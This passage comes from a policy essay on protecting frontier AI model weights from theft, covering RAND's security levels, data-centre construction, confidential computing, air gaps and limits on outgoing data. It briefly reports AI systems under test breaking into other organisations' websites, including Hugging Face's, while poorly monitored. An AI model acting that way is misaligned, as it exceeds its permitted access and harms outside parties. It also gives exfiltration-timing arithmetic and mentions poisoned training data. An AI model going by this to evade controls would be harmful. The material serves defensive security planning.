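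| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with inside access | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | Critical protections built into hardware, four independent layers |
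| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on an isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

The budgets rise by a factor of ten or a hundred from each level to the next. The leading states can each mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. A company might therefore reasonably expect to be the target of an SL4 operation, but whether it should expect an SL5 operation depends on how badly a state wants its model.

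The third category includes both insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, and crime syndicates. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The researcher has far less money than a syndicate but may already have a password that the syndicate would spend months trying to get. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, and RAND describes them as one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

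To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The other four were independent AI experts who used to work at such companies. More than half therefore had ties to the companies that a rule based on the scale would bind. These experts gave RAND knowledge that outsiders lack, but their ties may also have made them more alert to the costs of a measure.

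The researchers listed 38 attack methods in nine groups. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it. They also included some methods that most of the experts who commented thought were likely to work soon, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. They then scored how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

The score describes the chance that a single operation using that method succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. It roughly summarises the experts' views, as what RAND calls a "center of mass" rather than a calculated average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND counted a method as feasible if it scored above 1. It generally put the defence against a method at the lowest level whose attackers could use it, then adjusted the levels in further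 discussions with the experts. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories of attacker and more than 1 for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

A score for one operation understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%. RAND gives other reasons to think its scores may be too low. States probably use methods unknown to outsiders, and they reuse their tools. An outsider might estimate that finding a flaw in a web browser costs $500,000, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for very little.

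### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed about basic questions at the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A duty to reach the "highest achievable" level would apply at the levels where the experts agree least.

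They also disagreed about specific measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others found such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The limit on outgoing data caused what RAND calls "heated debate". Supporters thought it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal business, but opponents thought it would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. If the opponents are right, the invented cost of $75 million in the earlier example is far too low and the benefit far too high, and only wording as strong as "whatever the leaders do" would make the hardware compulsory.

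Many experts independently stressed the need for modern, well-run basic systems, because without them a security team can't see what is happening on its own network. There was also strong support for confidential computing, which keeps data and weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology promising but not yet ready for commercial services.

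RAND warns against using the levels as a compliance standard. The levels match security measures to types of attackers but don't specify which attackers a company ought to stop, so a legislator who wrote "SL4" into a law would still have to justify that choice. The scale also covers only theft of the weights, not misuse through the ordinary service.

The scale also covers only part of what a thief might want. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to the know-how behind a model, such as a better training method. They report that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A competitor with enough computers could use a stolen method in every model it trains afterwards. Know-how is also harder to protect than weights, because an employee can give away the main idea in a short conversation. A company might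 therefore aim for SL4 for its weights and the equivalent of SL2 for its methods. A duty to provide "the highest achievable security" would leave that choice open unless it specified what the company has to secure.

### Where the leading companies stand

Little public evidence shows which security levels the companies have reached. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that the measures at the lower levels, SL1 and SL2, match good industry practice, and that most leading developers "might already be implementing" them. This is a cautious guess that isn't based on an inspection. They thought SL3 was probably achievable within a recognisable company structure, but that SL4 and SL5 would involve major trade-offs.

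In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections for the weights of one of its models. It aimed to stop most non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. The announcement did not show whether the protections would stop the attackers they were designed for.

More recently, large companies failed to take basic precautions when they tested advanced AI systems on machines connected to the internet, according to *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026). The systems broke into other organisations' websites, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face and the Australian healthcare system. The developers monitored the tests poorly, so they noticed most of the incidents only long afterwards. McKinney and Python work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation.

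These incidents concern control over tests. None shows that anyone could have copied a model's weights, and a company that runs its experiments badly can still guard its weights well. But the experts RAND interviewed stressed the importance of a security team being able to see what is happening on its own systems. A company that fails for weeks to notice its own software breaking into a website has reason to doubt that it would notice someone slowly stealing its weights.

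RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, the highest level on its scale, was "currently not possible". It did not think products then on the market could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. It believed the missing measures needed development work but not fundamentally new research. If that is still true, no operator meets SL5 today, and a duty to reach it would have to set a future deadline.

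### How AI-assisted hacking moves the scale

RAND defined its attackers partly by how many skilled people they have and how long those people work. AI systems that can carry out an attack make skill a weaker guide to how dangerous an attacker is. In an earlier RAND study, novices struggled with hacking tasks even with an AI model's help. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and they almost never solved the harder tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had made hacking abilities far more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people with no special expertise.

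Suppose an operation needs ten professionals for three months, which would put it in the third category. If AI agents could do nine tenths of the work, one professional could do the rest in the same time. The operation would be just as dangerous, but many more people could afford it. A company that assessed its opponents by their staff and budgets would be unprepared for these smaller ones.

SL2 would still mean a system that stops most opportunistic professionals, but the list of measures needed to stop them would have to grow. An operator that passed an SL2 assessment in 2024 and changed nothing may no longer be at SL2, even if every control still works as designed. A law or contract that refers to the levels should therefore define them by the attackers they must stop and require regular updates to the list of measures.

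The shift is uneven, however, because software that finds flaws in code helps with some of the nine groups of attack much more than others. It does not help an attacker carry a device past a guard or get an accomplice hired. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix their own flaws. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, include research on more secure AI-written code among their ten most important priorities, and warn that careless use of such code could add new flaws faster. For now, operators are safest assuming that attacks through software have become cheaper, while bribery and break-ins cost about as much as before.

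### A test for "highest achievable"

An operator could use the comparison with peers and the comparison with attackers together, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Peers' practice shows that a measure is possible, but the peers may all be too weak. The attacker scale shows what would be enough, though its top levels require measures that nobody has built.

The operator would start by naming the most capable attacker it intends to stop and justifying that choice by what its model could do in the wrong hands. It would then adopt every relevant control that any comparable operator already runs, since those controls are clearly achievable. For each further measure listed for its chosen level, it would install the measure, set a date for doing so, or prove under the *Edwards* test that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. It would repeat the exercise whenever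 the model or the attackers' abilities change substantially. This standard is stricter than "reasonable" or "state of the art", but an operator can comply with it, which nobody could guarantee under an absolute duty.

An operator may do everything achievable and still be unable to stop the attacker it named. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that meets its limits may keep running while the EPA reviews the remaining risk. German nuclear law is stricter. In its 1978 ruling on the Kalkar reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the authorities may not license a plant if engineers cannot yet build the precautions that are necessary according to current science. Applied to AI, this approach would forbid a company to run a sufficiently dangerous model until it could protect the weights. A "highest achievable" duty is weaker because operators that have done everything achievable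 may continue, so anyone who wants the Kalkar result has to write it into the duty separately.

### How high to aim

Some researchers and campaigners want the most capable models to have the strongest protection, and want the government to help set it, pay for it or both. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements by importance. A national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first. Confidential computing came fourth, joint public and private investment sixth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for model weights eighth. The argument behind the list is that a few private companies now face attackers no company can handle alone.

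The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds that a company's internal models, such as future products still in testing and specialised models that help with AI research, may be more valuable to China than the ones it sells. If so, protecting only the models that customers can use would leave some of the most valuable targets unprotected.

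*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would take the choice of level away from the companies. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does for laboratories that handle pathogens. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. More dangerous models would need more protection, just as a laboratory that studies a deadly virus has to meet stricter rules than one that studies yeast.

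Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue in *EFF to Lawmakers* that new rules should start from established good practice, deal with immediate risks that recent incidents have demonstrated, and close gaps in existing law. They say that, according to reports on the Hugging Face incident, long-established measures such as better isolation of the test systems and better monitoring could have prevented it or made it less serious. Some members of a US House subcommittee doubt that new law is needed. At a hearing on 2 December 2026, they suggested that current legislation may already provide suitable ways to enforce security (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

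The EFF has good evidence for its starting point. Eight layers of defence around its weights are of little use to a company that cannot isolate a test system, and a rule requiring proven measures is easier to write and enforce. But the incidents the EFF cites are known because someone detected and reported them, and none involved a foreign agency trying to take a model quietly. They show that good practice would have prevented those failures, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop a state. RAND's experts mostly thought that would take a good deal more.

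The two sides are closer on the order of work. RAND also advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, but says a company that must climb several levels within a few years should start early on whatever takes longest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give physical facilities, staff vetting and checks on suppliers as examples. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether the law should make companies begin such work now, before anyone has shown publicly that a state has stolen a leading model.

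Starting now could waste money if the threat turns out to be smaller than RAND's experts feared, but waiting could be worse, because a copied file cannot be recalled and a secure building takes years to finish. For the most capable models, the case for starting the slow work early seems stronger than the case for waiting. It is weaker for the many models that are no better than ones anybody can download, which the EU code already exempts.

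### What it costs and who should pay

The top levels require more than spending on equipment. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. If a serious fault stopped the model, an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the cause, and customers would have to wait. Protecting know-how at this level would also affect employees' private lives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, a ban on remote work involving protected methods, and living quarters on site. Some researchers would refuse to work under these conditions, and a company that lost them might fall behind competitors with weaker security.

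Supporters of high security levels have partial answers to these objections. RAND notes that software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them can reduce the conflict between security and productivity. A company can also apply different levels to different assets, so that researchers who never touch the most valuable material keep ordinary working conditions. Neither measure does much to reduce the cost of a new site, a large fixed cost that the biggest companies can bear more easily. A rule that applied to every hosted model would push smaller operators out of the market, but limiting it to the most capable models would avoid most of this.

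The argument for public funding starts from the fact that a security failure can harm society much more than it harms the company. In the earlier example, the outgoing data limit cost $75 million a year and prevented $50 million of harm. Suppose instead that it prevented $120 million of harm, of which only $30 million would have fallen on the company. The company would not buy the hardware out of self-interest, although the public would be better off if it did. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in this kind of measure, which a company "cannot justify commercially".

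This reasoning shows that someone should pay, but not yet that taxpayers should. A legal duty would also make the company install the hardware, and the cost would fall on its customers, who benefit from the product being protected. Governments usually handle factory pollution this way rather than buying the filters themselves. A subsidy would also protect a private asset for its owners at public expense.

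The case for public help is stronger for things that a company cannot buy or that the whole industry could share. Only a government can pass on classified warnings about a foreign agency or give employees security clearances. For reasons like these, RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Research on a secure hardware module is another candidate for public help, because every operator could use the result and no single company has reason to pay for all of it.

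Some of the people who recommend such spending could benefit from it. Three of the researchers behind *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and the paper states that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Dan Lahav, one of the three Irregular researchers, co-founded the company and helped write RAND's 2024 report. Sella Nevo of RAND worked on both the paper and the 2024 report, as well as the later study of know-how. The scale and much of the case for aiming at the top of it therefore come from an overlapping group of people. That is common in a young field and doesn't make them wrong, but a government should get a second opinion before it pays for SL5.

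Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a scale of attackers doesn't set that limit. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts defining the harms and the acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in UK policy. Until a government defines them, each operator will choose which attacker to prepare for, knowing what it costs to defend against each level.

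## Securing the building, the hardware and the network

An operator that wants to keep a foreign intelligence agency away from its model weights has to begin with measures that take years, such as a new building or a new kind of chip. Much of the public guidance on these measures dates from 2026, and some is still in draft.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026) set out a first version of the requirements for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre firms. They assume the attacker RAND described for SL5, a leading state running a top-priority operation. Version 0.1 covers only measures with long lead times. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to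 it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

There is less guidance for the levels a company can reach now. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that AI data centres lack established security standards of their own. Their paper is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-239, which was open for public comment until 25 September 2026. It analyses threats to the computers, storage and networks and suggests defences, but leaves the site, the building, and power and cooling to separate work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. A newer specification from the European standards body ETSI, described in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets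 security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, covers areas including access control and data protection on the machines that host AI.

RAND is also working on a standard for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented it at a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July. RAND's 2024 report already lists concrete measures for that level, which operators can start on now.

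The table gives a rough order of planning, based on how hard each control is to add later.

| Control | Decide before | Why it is hard to add later |
|---|---|---|
| Site and walls | Buying land or signing a lease | The secure area needs an unbroken enclosure, with room for fences and checkpoints around it |
| Guards and alarms | Fixing the floor plan | Guards have to reach any alarm within minutes |
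| Shielding | Construction | The shield has to cover walls, doors and every opening for pipes and cables |
| Chips | The chip maker finishes its design | Nobody can add a hardware feature to a finished chip |
| Links between sites | Deciding where to train models | Strict limits may rule out training one model at several sites |
| Isolation of the weights | Writing the software that trains and serves models | Many existing tools expect full access to the weights |

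### Site, guards and alarms

Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for highly classified information. They divide a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any machine with a network path to the protected models has to be in a Red Zone. Black Zones can be in the same building but have no such path.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an enclosure without gaps and muffle sound so that nobody outside can listen in. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, and even those must not open. At every entrance, people pass through a small space between two interlocking doors, where sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind an authorised person. Fences and checkpoints further out give guards a chance to notice intruders before they reach the zone.

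ICD 705 requires guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes where sensitive material is accessible in the room, and within 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers before they leave. Staff can't lock a running server in a container, so a data centre would probably have to meet the five-minute limit. An operator that relies on a police station 20 minutes away would miss both limits. It needs its own guards on site day and night, posted close enough to reach the machines in time.

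How much of ICD 705 an operator needs depends on what it wants to protect. Thiergart and colleagues would apply a smaller set of rules to a company that worries only about theft of weights and encryption keys, and a larger set to one that also worries about sabotage or stolen research methods. Soundproofing, for example, protects methods that staff discuss aloud, but weights don't need it because a terabyte of numbers is too much to read out.

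An operator can reach SL3 with less construction. RAND asks for at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path from public areas to the machines. It suggests hourly sweeps for intruders and monthly searches for unauthorised devices. The operator or a high-end security firm should manage the guards, rather than the building's owner. An operator could meet these requirements in a rented building.

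Renting computers becomes harder at higher security levels. At SL3, the servers that hold the weights can't also run other companies' programs, though ordinary cloud servers do. At SL4, the operator's machines need at least their own room, and RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet the rest of the requirements for storing weights. An operator that rents its computers therefore has to settle these points in the contract before the cloud company assigns it space.

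### Shielding against leaked signals

Computers give off radio waves and sound, and their power use changes slightly with the work they do. A spy with the right equipment can sometimes reconstruct part of what a machine is processing from these signals. RAND describes how the CIA studied the signals that an Egyptian cipher machine gave off, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. Security agencies use the name TEMPEST for both these attacks and the defences against them.

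Many experts think nobody could steal a whole model this way, because the signals carry too little data. An encryption key is a much easier target. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so a one-terabyte file of weights is about 30 billion times larger. A spy who gets the key can decrypt a copy of the weights that an accomplice has taken by other means.

The SL5 draft requires an electromagnetic shield around each Red Zone, filtered power lines and wired equipment throughout. It bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices inside. The machines that process the most sensitive models also need shielded racks, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion in power) at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure the racks need the full 100 decibels, since the room already has a shield, and they invite evidence.

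RAND's measures for SL4 are cheaper. Machines that store weights should not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall with strangers on the other side. RAND reserves full protection for SL5. An operator whose likely attackers are criminals would probably benefit more from spending its shielding money elsewhere.

### Chips and suppliers

Attackers can compromise a server before the operator first switches it on. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, among the most serious threats to AI data centres. A typical server has a small second computer on its main circuit board, which lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely. An attacker who controls this second computer can change how the server starts up, and some malicious firmware survives when the operator wipes the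 disks and reinstalls everything.

The usual defence is a hardware root of trust, a component that checks each piece of software before it runs. Under the SL5 draft, an operator must also test a sample of AI chips from each delivery, for example to see whether they reject firmware without a valid signature. It must inspect critical parts with X-rays and other methods, keep a list of its suppliers, and require them to pass its security rules on to their own subcontractors. At SL4, RAND calls for an operator to audit the source code behind all the hardware it uses. In 2024, RAND described graphics processors (the chips most companies use for AI) and network cards as particularly large gaps.

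Operators have limited choice of supplier because few companies make leading AI chips. The draft asks them to use several suppliers where possible, and to add extra checks where the market doesn't offer several. Buying several kinds of chip can create a problem, because a thief needs to break the security of only one kind. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a 2026 newsletter by elsiejang1, points out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, each with a different security design. At the time, Google's chips did not support confidential computing.

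Power equipment also has long lead times. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report predicting that deliveries of generators and transformers from China would slow as competition over AI intensified. Even if that prediction proves wrong, ordering spares early is a cheap precaution for a site that could otherwise wait months for a replacement. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposes that the Commerce Department map these supply chains and discourage companies from buying the parts in China.

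Timing matters most for chip security features, which take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell buyers to give chip makers their requirements at the design stage. A company that buys chips by the hundred thousand may be able to influence a design, but a smaller operator has to choose from what is on sale. Its "highest achievable" security is therefore lower until a larger customer or a government gets the missing features built.

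### Confidential computing, step by step

Encryption protects model weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and on an ordinary server anyone with full control of the machine can then copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the AI chip, or accelerator, keep the decrypted weights in memory that the rest of the server (the host) can't read.

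A system that meets the SL5 draft would work roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator. The key never leaves the chip and serves as its identity.
2. When the accelerator starts, its hardware checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. It also records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads, which changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The accelerator signs the fingerprints with a protected key. The result is an attestation, a signed statement of which software the chip is running.
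4. A separate computer that controls the weights checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
5. If both checks succeed, it sends the weights in encrypted form. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory and only then decrypts them.
6. The accelerator runs the model and encrypts the answer before it lets the host read that memory again.

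Large models run on many accelerators at once, so the chips also have to check one another's attestations and encrypt what they exchange.

If a dishonest administrator installs an altered program that saves the weights to a disk, the fingerprint no longer matches, the fourth step fails, and the machine never receives the weights. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so if the approved program has a flaw that leaks data, the fingerprint still matches and the machine receives the weights. This is why RAND wants the protected part of the chip to run only audited code, which can output nothing except the model's answers.

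Confidential computing is particularly useful when several companies share the work of running a model. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" in which customers want to protect their data, developers want to protect their weights, and the data centre's owner wants protection from both groups' software. NVIDIA has published a design that lets a developer run its model on a customer's machines and keep control of the weights, while the customer controls which data goes in and where the answers go. Both can check the attestation. Anthropic describes confidential computing as one part of its effort to protect its weights.

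Thiergart and colleagues identify three ways that chips now on sale fall short of SL5. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection and software checks depend partly on the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protections may also defeat the accelerator's. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Finally, current chips can't stop an attacker from combining approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks data.

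In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the system doesn't have to trust the main processor, and firmware checks the order of operations. An operator could also run only larger blocks of code that it has verified in advance. That wouldn't require a new chip, but it could make the software harder to build and change.

These gaps matter most to a developer whose model runs in someone else's data centre. It depends on the chip much more than a company with its own guarded building, which has some protection against the physical attacks the chip maker excludes from its protections. For now, confidential computing is worth adding as one layer of security among several, but an operator shouldn't rely on it to make up for a poorly secured building or careless administrators.

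### Encryption inside and between sites

Attackers can tap the cables between sites. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in a row at each connection, from different manufacturers, so that if one has a hidden flaw, the other still protects the traffic. The US National Security Agency calls this the "Rule of Two".

If a state had a hypothetical 2% chance of being able to break each of two devices, and the chances were independent, it would have a 0.04% chance of being able to break both. But two manufacturers may use the same flawed software library, and then the second device adds little protection. An operator should therefore check what each device contains as well as who made it.

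Both devices must meet at least the third of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption equipment. The government has stronger devices, which private companies generally can't buy without its help. Cables that carry traffic from the most sensitive machines out of the Red Zone also need hardened, alarmed conduits, even though the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary rules for classified facilities require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

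Thiergart and colleagues still doubt that these measures would protect long-distance links against the strongest states. If the measures are inadequate, an operator may have to train each model in one building. That would be a serious constraint, because companies now combine distant sites to get enough power and computing capacity. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects data centres through dedicated fibre-optic cables to train one model across them.

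### Isolating the machines that hold the weights

The draft SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside world. It contains smaller areas called Weight Enclaves, which house the machines that use the most sensitive weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Data too large for an enclave's limited outgoing connection has to leave on an encrypted disk.

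Researchers' daily work would change because they could not experiment interactively inside an enclave. They would have to write the code elsewhere, test it, get it signed and send it in. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights could run in the wider isolated network, where the rules are looser. Training one model in several enclaves might mean carrying disks between buildings every day, an idea that Thiergart and colleagues themselves call speculative.

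Incoming data is also a danger, since an attacker could hide instructions or corrupted examples in material the company uses for training. Under the draft, all outside data goes to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

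Air gaps also fail in practice. One expert told RAND that classified networks made unintended outside connections about 300 times a year. RAND also cites a survey that found 17 families of malware, over a 15-year period, built to cross air gaps on USB devices. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends running a test program next to the weights to keep trying to reach the internet. If the program succeeds, the security team learns that the air gap has failed, ideally before an attacker does.

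An operator aiming for SL3 can isolate its weights without cutting off the whole company. RAND wants the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do nothing else, and wants staff to use them only through software that makes copying difficult. It offers three ways to do this:

- Staff use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as sending text to the model and receiving text back.
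- Staff run any code they like, but the system limits how much data can come out, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
- Staff work freely in a closed room, on computers with no outside connections, and can't carry storage devices in or out.

A public service needs the first of these. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise recommends that programs reach the weights only through a narrow, hardened interface. Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers the layout around that interface, dividing a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. Customers' requests arrive at a gateway in the access zone, so the machines that hold the weights don't have to connect directly to the internet. An attacker has to get through the gateway first, but a path from the internet to the weights still exists.

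### How much a bandwidth limit can do

A limit on outgoing data could prevent a thief from sending a model's weights out over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* explains that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that, whatever method they used. Unlike most security measures, the limit works even if nobody notices the attack. RAND recommends enforcing it in hardware at SL4, for example with cables of limited capacity. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data.

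Copying a hypothetical model's one terabyte of weights (eight trillion bits) out of a network would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second. The slower transfer gives a security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

But a popular service can't run on one megabit per second. If it sends its customers a million tokens a second, at two bytes per token, its ordinary answers take up 16 megabits per second. Any limit that allows this traffic would also allow data the size of the weights to leave in about six days.

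The real risk is greater because a thief doesn't need the whole file. RAND notes that a model can still work well if a thief copies only four bits of each weight, and that for some models, stealing just a quarter of the model might be dangerous. It advises operators to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size. The table uses 100 gigabytes for this smaller target. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also treats the compressibility of weights as a reason for strict limits.

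| Outgoing rate (illustrative) | One terabyte leaves in | 100 gigabytes leave in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 16 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row shows RAND's example for SL4, a yearly limit of 5% of the size of the weights. That limit would allow about 800 tokens a second for all customers together, while the service in the example sends more than a thousand times as many. A total limit therefore can't protect a popular service by itself, and the experts who told RAND that such limits would badly harm legitimate use were right about services of this size. The experts who disagreed may well be right about a model that only a few hundred researchers use.

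Operators can still get some protection from a limit if they combine it with other measures. The first is to compress the answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that text can be compressed much more than model weights, so compressing answers allows a tighter limit. If answers shrank to a tenth of their size, 1.6 megabits per second would be enough. Sending out the smaller target of 100 gigabytes would then take 5.8 days rather than 14 hours.

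The second is to check outgoing data. A careful thief would hide a little stolen data among genuine answers, because filling the whole connection with weights would leave no room for answers and customers would complain within minutes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking that outgoing answers come from the model, and suggests blocking any message that doesn't match an incoming request. If such checks kept hidden data below 1% of the compressed traffic, stealing 100 gigabytes would take about 19 months. The 1% is an assumption, and the operator would have to test whether its checks achieve it.

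The third is to limit each machine separately. If 1,000 machines share the work equally, each sends only 16 kilobits per second before compression, and a thief who controls one needs almost 16 years to take the full terabyte. But the machines run the same software, so a flaw in one probably exists in all. A thief who controls all 1,000 could take a different part of the file from each and again finish in six days. Separate limits help most against an intruder who controls only one machine, so an operator should make it as hard as possible to move from one machine to another.

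These measures protect the weights file. They do nothing against distillation, which relies on answers that are supposed to leave.

### Isolation and public access

The SL5 draft avoids most of this conflict by forbidding outside network connections, so the public cannot reach anything on the network. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, because they expect such a model to earn more through internal research than through customers. The company could keep its best model for internal use and sell access to a weaker one.

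The ban on outside connections would remove the danger to a hosted model, but customers could no longer use it. Screening doesn't solve the problem either, because customers' prompts are outside data. Each one would need to pass the same checks as training data, and those checks aren't yet reliable against a skilled attacker.

In its 2024 report, RAND exempted models that serve customers from isolation, even though it judged that standard products could not protect them from a capable state. An operator that relied on the exemption could therefore follow the rule and still lack that protection. RAND recommended developing a hardware device that would hold the weights and do nothing except run the model.

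Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed sites designed to run finished models at SL5. They would split the system into strictly separate parts and connect them with data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. According to RAND, companies could build such a site today with proven technology.

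The drawback is that the service would look very different from a chatbot. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (March 2026), Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a systems security specialist, presented a design of this kind with intermittent availability, fixed software, no networking, specially built equipment and very few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside" against a state attacker.

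An emergency agency could use such a site to analyse a chemical spill if it can wait for the answer, but a travel company could not use it for a chatbot that searches live flight prices. Fixed software would also make it slow to replace a model or correct a fault. RAND recognises these limits and recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

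The claim that the design is "buildable today" also deserves some caution. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, which suggests that nobody has yet run a full-size site, and proven parts can still fail when combined. Even so, since the August report, an operator can no longer reasonably answer a demand for SL5 by citing RAND's 2024 view that it was not possible. It has to explain why its own service can't work within the limits of the new design.

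Some services might compromise by splitting the work between a strong model and a weaker one. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests keeping the most capable model behind a very strict limit on outgoing data, where it only answers short questions from a weaker model that writes the full text for the customer. Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for research inside a company, with the strong model sending out only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out. The weaker model is easier to steal but worth less to a thief. Customers would get somewhat lower quality, especially on long tasks where the strong model's detailed work matters, and the strong model would still receive questions that originate with strangers.

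### What "highest achievable" can mean for a public service

Anyone drafting a duty to provide the "highest achievable" security has to decide whether the model must stay open to the public. If it doesn't have to, the best achievable protection is to disconnect it, and the duty works like the factory law that could require a guard even if the guard made the grinding wheel useless. If it does, the duty requires the best protection that still lets the public use the model over the internet, which on present evidence falls short of SL5.

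Under the second reading, an operator still has much to do. It can complete the SL3 measures now and add several from SL4, such as separate rooms for its machines, hardware limits on what each machine sends out, and confidential computing where its chips support it. It can also compress and check the model's answers before sending them. For new sites and chips, the duty should require a dated plan. None of this justifies telling customers or regulators that the service would withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state.

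Models that the public can't reach should meet a higher security standard. Isolating a model that only the operator's own researchers use will slow their work, but it won't drive away customers. The operator can start with the strictest rules and decide, before each public release, whether to accept the weaker protection that comes with a public connection. If the theft of a model would be intolerable, the operator can offer it only through an isolated site, to users who can accept the delays, or keep it internal until protection improves.

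## Deciding who gets access: staff, suppliers and customers

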